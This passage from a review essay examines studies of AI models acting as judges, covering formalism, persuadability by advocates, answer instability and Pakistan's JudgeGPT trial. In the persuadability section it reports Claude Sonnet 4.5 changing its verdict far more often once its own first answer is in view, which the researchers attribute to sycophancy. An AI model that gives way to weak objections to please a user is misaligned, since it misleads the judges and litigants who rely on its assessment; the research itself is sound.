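GPT-5 also scored 100% when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and that they had deliberately set the parties' sympathetic traits. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. Posner and Saran attribute high scores to "reasoning", in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. But GPT-4o is not a reasoning model and scored higher than two that are, and the two papers disagree about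 whether Llama 4 Scout is a reasoning model.

Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, is the newest model in either study. Posner and Saran left GPT-5.2 out of the war-crimes appeal because it would have had to work from summaries. Developers have since released stronger models, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of either experiment with them.

The 200 runs of GPT-5 are repeated answers to eight versions of one problem, so they show that it solves this problem reliably, but not how often it would get a different one right. The judges had no clerks and less than an hour, so their score probably understates how well they do in real cases. Neither experiment varied the skill of the advocates. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) does, with 20 models and model set-ups as judges.

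### What counts as an error

Like the earlier researchers, Posner and Saran call any departure from the designed answer an error. This is fair for Wyoming, whose rule leaves little room for choice. Under South Dakota's standard, however, judges weigh the place of the injury, the place of the conduct, the parties' homes and the centre of their relationship, and according to its commentary a shared home state is only "likely" to prevail. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and Parker's medical treatment were all in Kansas. Posner and Saran are not sure that such a ruling is wrong.

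If a South Dakota court may rule either way, only the three judges who departed from Wyoming's rule clearly got the law wrong, and the judges' error rate falls from 48% to 5%. Two of those three openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

Fourteen of the 26 judges who departed from the designed answer in South Dakota misapplied the test for the parties' homes, for example by looking at where the parties lived after the accident. Neither formalists nor realists would defend that mistake. GPT-4o made it in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, and GPT-5 never made it. This is the best evidence in either study that a newer model did something better than the judges, because it doesn't depend on a theory of judging.

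We learn less from the experiment about whether rules constrain judges more than standards do, because the two states' laws differ in content as well as in form. The judges gave the designed answer in 10 of 13 cases (77%) under Wyoming's rule and 22 of 48 (46%) under South Dakota's standard. But a judge who always applied the law of the accident scene would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong, even if the form of the law had no effect on her. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the shared home state, so it followed South Dakota's standard in every case and Wyoming's rule in none. To separate form from content, researchers would need a rule that favours the shared home state or a standard that favours the accident scene.

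Some judges may have disliked the cap. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann report some bias toward plaintiffs in both states. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps, so judges commonly consider them unjust. A realist can argue that legislatures cannot foresee every case, and that judges who bend the law to avoid a bad result maintain public confidence in it.

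Formalists reply that judges may bend the law for the worse. Posner and Saran give the example of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, but many also weighed the seriousness of the crime. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that decisions based on an algorithm's predictions could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The realist defence also works better for the cap than for the war-crimes appeal. A judge who cites a public policy exception gives the losing side something to appeal, but one who is harder on Vuković for mocking the tribunal and writes only about specific direction does not.

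### The official story

Posner and Saran attribute the models' formalism mainly to training on the "official story" of judging. Opinions and textbooks describe judges as applying settled rules to the facts, so a model trained on these texts learns how judges say they decide. A model could read every reason written in the war-crimes experiment without learning that the defendant's character mattered. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner called the gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them the "paradox of the official story". He and Saran add that the formalism may also come from developers training the models to respect the rule of law.

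The official story about how judges behave is a plausible explanation for GPT-5's perfect score, but nobody has tested it directly, and the older models' results don't fit it well. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout presumably learned from much the same kinds of legal text as GPT-5, yet both tended to avoid the damages cap, as the judges did. All 21 of GPT-4o's wrong decisions were in the version where South Dakota's standard called for the cap, and seven of them mentioned the cap as a reason. GPT-5's score may come more from careful reading of the materials than from a belief about how judges behave.

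Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o cannot be a better judge than the professionals, because it voted like the law students and nobody wants law students as judges. This argument seems hasty, because students are not ready to be judges for many reasons, including inexperience with witnesses and litigants, and it doesn't follow that their respect for precedent is one of them. The resemblance is also limited. The students often discussed policy, which GPT-4o never did, and Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent more rigidly than the students.

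Posner and Saran's worry about imitation is harder to answer. A model that fully imitated human judges would decide cases partly on realist grounds but write formalist reasons, so its opinions would hide why it decided as it did. They doubt that a democracy would accept such a judge. Human judges already seem to do some of this, and Spamann and Klöhn could detect it only by giving different judges different versions of the same appeal. This check is much easier to run on a model, and Volokh already recommends a version that changes the parties' race.

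Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that courts should use AI to support human judgment, not to replicate it. In *Judge AI*, they can imagine models deciding low-stakes disputes in which a rule applies mechanically, with human judges reviewing the decisions. The Wyoming version of Parker's case has such a rule, but the dispute is over $500,000, so it is not low-stakes. In the South Dakota version, no rule applies mechanically because the court has to decide how much the shared home state should count.

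## An experiment on how far advocates can sway a model acting as judge

South Dakota's standard leaves room for argument, so a model's ruling in Parker's case could depend on which side argues better. To some extent it should, because the parties get no real hearing from a judge who cannot change her mind. But if a judge simply follows the better advocate, the lawyers decide the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle, who teaches law at Maynooth University in Ireland, and David Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, test where models fall between these extremes. They define persuadability as how much a judge's verdicts depend on who argues the case.

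### Fifteen hard cases and four advocates

On an easy question, a competent judge should reach the right answer whatever the lawyers say, as GPT-5 did in every run of Posner and Saran's car accident case. Suttle and Lillis therefore wanted questions on which good judges disagree. They took five cases each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court, all with at least one dissenting judge. They used OpenAI's o1 model to summarise the facts and the legal arguments.

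GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, with instructions to be as convincing as possible while staying faithful to the facts. For half of the arguments, the advocate saw only the facts and the legal question, and for the other half it also saw the real parties' arguments.

In each trial, the judge model read the facts, the question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate, and then named a winner. Suttle and Lillis gave the same 1,200 randomly assembled prompts to 20 judges (some of them the same model with more or less reasoning), for a total of 24,000 trials. They assigned sides to the advocates at random, so an advocate that won far more than half the time did so because of its arguments, not better cases.

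### The formula

For two advocates who meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the judge's persuadability is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

This measure is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins. Suppose a strong and a weak advocate argue the age discrimination case ten times, with the strong one representing the employee in five trials and the employer in the other five. The table shows invented verdicts from four kinds of judge.

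| Judge | Employee's wins with the strong advocate | Employee's wins with the weak advocate | Strong advocate's wins | p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds for the employee | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Leans toward the employee, but listens | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 0.3 |
| Always follows the strong advocate | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 |

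When the two sides swap advocates, a party's chance of winning changes by twice the score. For the second judge, the employee's chance falls from 100% to 40%, a change of 60 percentage points.

With more than two advocates, Suttle and Lillis add up the difference in wins for every pair and divide by twice the total number of trials. If the strong advocate beats one rival 8–2 and another 9–1, and the rivals split their ten trials 5–5, the score is (6 + 8 + 0) / 60, or about 0.23. Luck raises this score a little because every difference counts as positive. With about 100 trials per pair, as in the study, a judge that ignored the advocates would score about 0.04 on average.

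The formula gives the same score to a judge that keeps its ruling whatever the advocates argue and a judge that rules at random. Suttle and Lillis recognised this and ran further trials to tell the two apart.

### How often the stronger advocate won

Every judge model was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. The average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the more successful advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time. (Suttle and Lillis give the upper figure as 71%, both in the paper and in the shorter version they presented in June 2026, but the highest score in their results corresponds to 70%.) In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

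The table covers six of the 20 judges. The first two columns come from trials in which the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question, and the other three come from the follow-up trials.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate wins, average | Stronger advocate wins, most lopsided pairing | Verdict flips when the arguments swap places | Verdict changes after one opposing argument | Same, with the model's first answer in view |
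|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the follow-ups) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

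The large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the hardest to sway, but swapping the advocates in the most lopsided pairing still changed a party's chance of winning by 31 to 59 percentage points. The merits also affected these models' decisions, since they significantly favoured one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, whoever argued for it. DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model sided with the stronger advocate more often, on average 64% to 70% of the time. This is a problem for courts, which may prefer such models because they can run them on their own computers and keep the parties' filings private.

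An experiment on Chinese civil cases gives weak evidence that advocates can sway a model acting as judge. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), models played the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge in 30 cases, and a model scored how closely each ruling matched the real one. A stronger plaintiff raised the average score from 5.47 to 5.82, and a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. The scores don't show which party gained, and the same model served as judge and scorer.

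### Verdicts that change for no legal reason

Suttle and Lillis also reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. Between 11% and 58% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Seven of the 20 judges significantly favoured either the side presented first or the side presented second.

Some of these flips would have happened anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. To allow for this, Suttle and Lillis asked the judges to decide the cases without any arguments, and the judges gave their usual verdict in 71% to 97% of runs. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters for almost all the models, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of order. A model that gives its usual verdict 92% of the time can contradict itself in up to 15% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Gemini 3.1 Pro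 was that consistent and flipped in only 11% of trials, so order may not have affected it at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped in 18% of trials, compared with at most 6% by the same calculation.

Earlier evidence showed worse instability. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) starts from the case of a Virginia judge who lost his job for settling a child custody case by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme turned 500 split decisions of the US federal appeals courts into short questions, and Suttle and Lillis later drew their American cases from this collection. They put each question to three models from 2024, 20 times per model in identical words, with the setting for randomness at zero. If a model picked one party 14 times and the other 6 times, its stability on that question was 14/20, or 70%. They called a model unstable on a question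 if it ever changed its answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The reasoning model o1, whose randomness setting users couldn't lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received. The cause may be tiny rounding differences between the computers that run a model, but outsiders cannot check this.

One question on which all three models gave conflicting answers across runs concerned a Colorado law that kept lawyers and a treatment centre from using court records to send advertisements to people charged with drink-driving and traffic offences. Each ruling depended partly on whether the model found that the restriction went further than necessary. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers to various questions found no unsound analysis in any of them. The runs had weighed the arguments differently. A judge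 who asked only once would therefore get a respectable opinion without knowing that another run might favour the other party.

Newer models seem steadier on the verdict. In the trials without arguments, the large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time. Consistent reasoning is harder to get. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a test of four models, including Claude Opus 4, with 1,000 runs per task. The models were 97% to 100% consistent on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, but 17% to 61% consistent on complex legal analysis, where both the reasoning and the outcome had to match.

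People are not a steady benchmark either. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that human respondents disagreed much more than models did, even when the models came from different families and the prompts were worded differently. But models that agree may share the same mistake, and a litigant can appeal to a second judge because that judge may see the case differently.

### When only one side argues

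To test whether the models' verdicts were firm or arbitrary, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the opposite result. GPT-5 nano, which had seemed the least persuadable judge, changed its verdict 82% of the time. Apparently it could not tell a strong argument from a weak one, so two opposing arguments roughly cancelled out. The large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changed their verdicts in only 7% to 19% of trials, which suggests that their verdicts rested on a stable assessment of the case.

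In another version, the prompt also contained the model's own first answer. Suttle and Lillis expected models to anchor on that answer, and GPT-5.1 did become harder to sway. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 became easier to sway, going from 11% to 55%. They attribute Claude's increase to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user that models acquire when developers train them to be helpful. If a judge asks a model for its view and then types in the losing side's objection, the model may therefore give way even if the objection is weak.

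### What persuaded the models

An advocate may win by raising a legal point the judge would otherwise have missed, which improves the decision, or by presenting the same points more attractively, which does not. To find out which was happening, Suttle and Lillis had each of two models argue against a copy of itself before four judges, and gave only one copy the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. GPT-4o gained more from the help than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if it had been missing legal points. But only one of the eight results was significant on its own, and giving all the advocates the real arguments hardly narrowed the gaps between them. Legal content therefore plays some part in an advocate's success, but the size of its effect is unknown.

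They find a further hint of this in the differences between countries. Models probably know more American than Irish law, and in 34 of 40 comparisons they were more persuadable on the American cases, perhaps because the advocates had better legal material to work with. The evidence is thin because each country supplied only five cases. Also, with about 32 trials per pair of advocates in the Irish cases, a judge that ignored the advocates would score about 0.07 by chance, and several models scored close to that.

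Arguments based mainly on the text of the law also did better than those based mainly on its purpose, which fits the formalism that Posner and Saran found. GPT-5.1 relied mainly on the text in 35% of its arguments and GPT-4o in 14%. But advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, and that weak position could also be why they lose.

Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. Neither put GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently ranked it least persuasive, so the models may respond to something that lawyers don't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, which makes them a poor standard for judging the models. The experts on Volokh's panel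 might also disagree with each other.

### Litigants with unequal resources

*Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) is mainly concerned with access to justice, because a persuadable judge favours whoever can afford the best advocate. Suppose the employer in the age discrimination case hires a firm with an excellent drafting model, while the employee writes her own brief with an old one. If the judge then asks a model who should win, the employer's advantage counts twice, first with the model and then with the judge who reads its recommendation. Suttle made a similar point to Legal Futures about the British government's plan to give Crown Court judges AI assistants for "research and case analysis", since such analysis shapes decisions even when a human makes them.

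Cheap models might also reduce the inequality. The gap between advocates was usually smallest when Claude argued against Gemini, two models of similar skill, so a court could help by giving unrepresented litigants a good model. A rich party could still test hundreds of drafts on the court's own model and file the one that wins most often. The advocates in the study could not practise this way, so its figures may understate the advantage a rich party could gain.

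Suttle told Legal Futures that advocates should not affect outcomes to this extent. In the paper, he and Lillis are more cautious and do not specify a correct level of persuadability. Hard cases have no agreed answer, so a changed verdict could mean that the judge learned something or was merely swayed by good prose. They ask anyone evaluating a legal decision tool to measure its persuadability and disclose the result.

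Suttle also concedes that nobody has measured human judges on the same scale. Lawyers do affect outcomes in human courts. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, used the random assignment of felony cases to public defenders in Las Vegas to separate a lawyer's ability from the strength of her cases. With similar data on court-appointed lawyers, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) estimate that if half of those lawyers were as good as the top tenth, the racial gap in incarceration would shrink by 11%. But a defence lawyer also investigates, negotiates and advises her client, so these studies are weak evidence of how much a judge's verdict depends on the written argument. A direct comparison looks feasible, because a judge could read several pairs of 300-word arguments in the 50 minutes Klerman and Spamann allowed for one case.

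## The nationwide trial of an AI assistant for judges in Pakistan

In Pakistan, researchers gave a model to judges deciding real cases, whereas the experiments on persuadability and formalism used old or invented disputes. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report in *Courts of Tomorrow* that the trial included 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, in 118 district courts. They conclude that their assistant, JudgeGPT, helped courts resolve 6.3% more cases a year without a loss of quality. The evidence is strong that trained judges used the tool, weaker that courts got faster, and weakest on quality.

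### A short-staffed judiciary and its assistant

Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, 82% of them in the trial courts. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with eight in Brazil and 22 in the European Union. Before the AI assistant's trial began, each participating judge was deciding about 115 cases a month, with little help in research or drafting.

JudgeGPT is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a judge types a request, the program picks search terms and runs a keyword search on 128,292 Pakistani rulings and 943 statutes, which the researchers had cut into passages of several hundred words. The model uses the ten best matches to write an answer with footnotes that open the passages. It has hidden instructions to help with research, summaries, drafting and translation, and to cite only cases it has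 been given. It drafts a ruling only when a judge asks, while some courts' tools routinely write the first draft of a decision.

In *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, researcher Elliott Ash says the way to fix hallucinations is to attach a search tool, not just to build more intelligent models. But according to the article, the team reported no hallucination rate. Das and colleagues found that even good search-based systems make unsupported claims, so judges still have to open JudgeGPT's footnotes and read the cited passages.

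### The three arms

| Training | Access to JudgeGPT | Judges | Course began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, first group | Yes | 487 | March 2024 |
| Targeted, second group | Yes | 492 | September 2024 |
| Targeted, third group | Yes | 218 | February 2025 |
| Generic | Yes | 180 | February 2025 |
| Generic | No | 182 | February 2025 |

The targeted course was six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with assignments. In the assignments, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT and checked its output against the sources. The generic course covered technology and law more broadly, including machine learning, search tools and bias, but did not teach judges to use JudgeGPT. Because every judge took some course, the lectures and certificates alone cannot explain differences between the arms. The Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, asked for the targeted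 arm to be by far the largest because demand for it was high.

The paper describes one random assignment to three arms, but the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, describes two lotteries. The first decided only whether the 979 judges who signed up in February 2024 got the tool and the targeted course in March or September. In October, a second lottery divided 580 later applicants among the last three groups. The earliest applicants therefore could not be assigned to either generic arm, and they may have been more enthusiastic about AI than later ones.

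Among all the judges surveyed, access with targeted training raised the share who said they used AI in their judicial work at least weekly by about 14 percentage points. But when Mehmood and colleagues counted only the third targeted group, which went through the same lottery as the generic arms, the difference was about 8 points and could have been due to chance.

### What the judges asked for

The platform's records show a larger difference. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while judges with the tool and generic training had sent fewer than 50. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that targeted training increased usage about fourfold. The early applicants' enthusiasm could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

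Use of JudgeGPT later fell despite the training. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 account holders logged in at least once, and they averaged 38 prompts that month. In May 2026, only 234 of 1,531 did, and they averaged 14. Some may have switched to other chatbots. Even among the judges without JudgeGPT, 55% said in the follow-up survey that they used AI at work at least weekly.

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to classify the conversations based on the judges' prompts. For the average judge, 40% of conversations included a general legal question, such as what the time limit is for a certain application. In about 17%, the judge asked the tool to improve a text, in 15% to write a new one, in 12% to find statutes or precedents, and in 8% to say how a particular case should be decided. In only 4% did the judge ask for a summary of a pasted document or for answers about it.

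They also classified conversations by what the judge wanted from the tool. In 18% of the average judge's conversations, the judge asked it to decide the case, supply the reasoning or write the opinion, with hardly any guidance beyond the facts. One judge described two brothers fighting over their late father's business and asked what "the fate of case" should be. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is true of most of the conversations, but 18% of the about 135,000 logged by May 2026 would be roughly 24,000. The logs don't show how often the judges adopted the answer.

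Targeted training shifted judges' use of the assistant toward improving and summarising text and away from general legal questions, where the risk of hallucination is higher. According to Telkom University, it also reduced the share of inappropriate delegation. The training treated summarising as low-risk, which is questionable because judges can't easily spot what a summary leaves out.

### From judges to districts

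Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district rather than by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues examined whether districts where more judges were trained sped up more. They defined a district's exposure as the number of its judges in the first targeted group divided by all the judges working there in 2023. A district with four of its 20 judges in that group has an exposure of 0.20, the median.

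The analysis of court speed leaves out the later groups because the latest statistics ended in December 2024. The generic arms started in 2025, so the trial cannot show whether targeted training, as opposed to access alone, made courts faster. The evidence for training is about how much judges used the tool and how they used it.

The calculation covers 118 districts from 2021 to 2024. In simplified form, it is

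cases resolved = district's usual level + change common to all districts that year + β × exposure (in 2024 only)

with further adjustments for the number of judges and vacancies. The estimate of β is 9,239, the number of extra cases a year if every judge in a district had been in the first group. At median exposure this gives 0.20 × 9,239, or 1,848 extra cases, which is 6.3% of the 29,201 cases that an average district resolves in a year.

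The standard error of β is 600, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,610 to 2,080 extra cases, or 5.5% to 7.1%. The interval is narrow, but it covers only sampling error and assumes that the model is right.

### How far to trust the 6.3%

A district's exposure depends on how many of its judges volunteered and how many of those volunteers won the lottery, and only the lottery was random. If districts with many volunteers were also pushing hardest to clear their backlogs, they could have sped up in 2024 without JudgeGPT. Comparing districts with the same share of volunteers would address this, but the main analysis adjusts only for staffing. Mehmood and colleagues did find that more exposed districts had similar caseloads and staffing to other districts before the trial and had not been speeding up relative to the others in earlier years.

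At median exposure, the model also predicts 1,848 extra cases whether a district has five judges or 200. In the small district, a single trained judge would have to account for all of them, but a typical judge resolves only about 1,400 cases a year. District size also matters because resolved cases nationwide rose by half between 2023 and 2024, from 3.3 million to nearly 5 million, and large districts presumably contributed more to that rise. Mehmood and colleagues tried another version that used the logarithm of the number of trained judges and accounted for court size separately. The effect was still positive, but with the full set of adjustments the 95% interval just included zero.

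The paper's summary statistics list exposure with a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although exposure is a share of judges and should not exceed 1. The paper does not explain this. It may be a mistake only in the table, but if those values went into the main calculation, a few extreme districts could have driven the result. That is less likely because the estimate stayed positive when Mehmood and colleagues left out any one region.

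The effect per judge is also surprisingly large. Dividing 9,239 by the 20 judges in an average district gives about 462 extra cases per trained judge per year, or 38.5 a month, a 33% increase. From March to August 2024, when only the first group and some test users had accounts, the average account holder sent about 27 prompts a month. Each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case on average. That could happen if judges reused a good template for many similar orders, but it seems unlikely when most prompts asked for legal information.

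The researchers also did not commit to this analysis in advance. The AEA RCT Registry entry listed case disposal rates among the outcomes in May 2024 but no longer did in November. The 2024 statistics did not exist yet, so the removal is no sign that anyone picked a favourable result. Mehmood and colleagues say they departed from their plan mainly because court records and platform data became available only after they registered the trial.

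David Autor, an economist at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that the 6.3% gain was credible and likely to grow as judges used the tool more. Some gain is plausible because the first group used JudgeGPT heavily in its early months and judges did not report working longer hours. But the true figure could be well outside the published interval.

### The return of $38.5 per dollar

The estimated savings depend on the same effect. Ten judges without JudgeGPT resolve 1,150 cases a month at 115 each. With the tool, each would resolve 153.5, so eight could do the same work. Mehmood and colleagues value two judges' salaries at $24,646 a year and subtract $624 for running JudgeGPT for the other eight, which leaves $24,022, or $38.5 for every dollar spent. (That this matches the 38.5 extra cases a month is a coincidence.)

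Pakistan did not cut any positions, and Mehmood and colleagues call the figure a benchmark for the value of the extra capacity. The cost covers computing and other infrastructure but not the labour of building and maintaining the tool or supporting users. When they assumed $20 per user per month instead of $6.50, the return fell to $11.8. The return is more sensitive to the productivity estimate. If the gain per judge were half as large, the court would need nine judges instead of eight, and the return would be about $16.6 even at $6.50 per user. JudgeGPT costs so little that even a modest gain could pay for it, provided that the decisions are no worse.

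### Whether quality held up

Mehmood and colleagues base their claim about quality on appeals and the text of judgments. Districts had about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and at median exposure the rate fell by roughly 0.2 per 1,000, or less than 1%. The drop is only marginally significant, and it is not significant under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. The result still suggests that JudgeGPT did not cause a large increase in appeals.

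These appeals go to another judge in the same district's courts. High Court decisions, including any that overturn a ruling, may take years and are not in the data. The statistics also stop nine months after the first judges got the tool, so they may leave out appeals filed in 2025 against rulings from late 2024.

Even complete appeal figures would miss many errors. Wrong decisions raise the appeal rate only if losing parties are more likely to appeal them than correct ones. To appeal because of a mistake, a losing party has to notice it and be able to afford an appeal. If the judge relied on a summary that left out her best argument, she is unlikely to notice. A better-written judgment may also persuade her to accept a wrong result. Fewer appeals could therefore mean that the decisions got better or only that the reasons became more convincing.

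For the text measures, judges in the courses submitted rulings they had written before and after the intervention. The main comparisons cover at most 259 of the 1,559 judges. Length and readability hardly changed. The number of references to statutes and precedents fell by about three from an average of seven, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with a large fall or a moderate rise. The number of references is also a poor measure of quality, because it counts an invented precedent the same as a real one.

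Mehmood and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compare each judge's earlier and later rulings for clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It rated the later ruling higher in 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. If nothing had changed, the figure would be about 50%, so nearly half the gap comes from lower ratings for the later rulings of judges without the tool. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups just includes zero.

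To check the model's ratings, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 of the pairs without knowing which ruling came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with GPT-5-mini 70.6% of the time. The model therefore seems about as good at this task as a lawyer, though the lawyers were not very consistent with each other. The check doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini prefers prose that a related model helped to write. A detection tool classified more of the text as AI-generated in rulings by judges who had JudgeGPT. For those with targeted training, the estimated difference was 8.5 percentage points.

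The larger problem is that the lawyers and the model saw only the rulings. Without the case file, they could not tell whether a judge had left out a witness, misread a contract or cited a precedent that doesn't support the point. A better and fairly cheap check would be to have lawyers take a random sample of rulings from each arm, verify every citation and compare the stated facts with the file.

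The paper's ethics appendix warns that access without targeted training may reduce the quality of opinions. The worry is sensible, but the results don't show such a reduction. The estimate for judges with the tool and generic training is higher than the estimate for those with targeted training, but it is so imprecise that we can learn almost nothing from it.

### Religious and gender bias

GPT-5-mini also scored 4,252 rulings from 0 to 3 for language biased against women and for invoking Islamic authority beyond what the case required. Gender was relevant in about 39% of the rulings and Muslim identity in about 32%. Access to JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the average gender score by 0.01 and lowered the average religious score by 0.03, but neither change was significant.

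These results rule out a large increase in biased language but not a moderate one. The control group averaged 0.26 for gender bias, and the 95% interval includes a rise of up to about 0.16, or 60% of that average. For religious bias, it includes a rise of up to about a third. The paper's conclusion also mentions bias in case outcomes, but the scores measure only wording, and a judge can refuse a Christian defendant bail in neutral language. Researchers could test the tool itself by giving it the same bail application with a Muslim name and a Christian one, as Volokh suggests doing with the parties' race.

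John Zeleznikow, a law professor at La Trobe University in Australia, told IEEE Spectrum that the trial had shown courts could deal with more cases more quickly, but that it was less clear whether the quality of justice had improved. It is also unclear from the evidence whether quality stayed the same.

### What litigants knew

All the participating judges gave informed consent, and ethics boards in Switzerland and Pakistan approved the study. In the ethics appendix, the researchers recognise that litigants could be harmed if AI-assisted decisions were worse or more biased, and say they addressed this by measuring quality and bias. The appendix contains nothing about telling litigants that their judge might be using JudgeGPT. The researchers surveyed judges but not litigants.

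The trial therefore offers no direct evidence on whether litigants find such help acceptable. The appeal rate doesn't show this, because people can't object to a tool they don't know about. A losing party who didn't know about JudgeGPT had no reason to ask whether the judge had checked its answer or had simply asked it who should win. The judges' support for using AI at work was already about 3.5 on a four-point scale and rose slightly with access, but this doesn't show what litigants think either.

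A practical argument for not telling litigants about the AI assistant is that those who knew might have appealed more often because they distrusted AI, which would have made appeals a worse measure of quality. But the researchers could have told litigants in some randomly chosen courts and not in others, then compared appeals and attitudes to measure the effect of disclosure.

### The Supreme Court's judgment

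In April 2025, while the trial was under way, Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled on the use of AI in courts. *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* (Jamali, 2025), a case note by a serving civil judge, describes the rent dispute in which the question arose. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah used the dispute's long delay to discuss what might speed up the courts.

According to Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency* (2025), the judgment welcomes AI for legal research, drafting and "decision making support", but says it must never become "a substitute for judicial decision-making". Shah's reason is that AI lacks compassion, ethical discernment and an understanding of human suffering. Nukta's *Use of AI in courts* reports that the judgment also warns of automation bias, cites a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of legal answers, and tells judges to "trust-but-verify".

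It is hard to tell from the JudgeGPT logs whether the tool supported judges or replaced their judgment. If a judge asks whether an accused smuggler should get bail, then thinks it over and decides for herself, the tool has arguably supported her, but if she copies the answer into her order, it has replaced her judgment. The prompt and the signed ruling may be the same in both cases.

The judgment mentions JudgeGPT with approval and names the researchers, whose ethics appendix cites the Supreme Court's recognition of such tools as a framework for oversight. The judgment was not an independent review of the tool, because Shah had a leading role in the judiciary's technology programme, and Mehmood and colleagues thank him for his guidance and support in developing JudgeGPT.

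The court asked the bodies that set judicial policy to write guidelines. *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2026) dates these to April 2026. The *National Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Institutions of Pakistan* require judges to record their independent reasoning when AI has assisted them. Users must also be able to identify which parts of a document AI wrote and explain how they verified them. That would make it easier to investigate a suspect ruling, but the guidelines do not expressly require courts to tell the parties that AI was used.

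## Systems that draft the decision in Shenzhen, Los Angeles and American arbitration

Pakistan's JudgeGPT drafts rulings only on request, but drafting is a regular stage of the case in a Shenzhen court, a Los Angeles pilot and a service of the American Arbitration Association. A model writes the first version of the decision, and a human reads it, changes it if necessary and signs it. The three systems differ mainly in when the human decides the case. If she hasn't decided before she reads the draft, it may determine her decision rather than just put it into words.

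### Shenzhen

The Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, in southern China, introduced its system in 2024. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) reports that the system covers almost all of the court's civil and commercial work and 85 steps of a case, from filing, through reading the file and holding the hearing, to writing the judgment. Before the hearing, the model lists the points in dispute and suggests an outline of questions for the judge. Afterwards it drafts the judgment.

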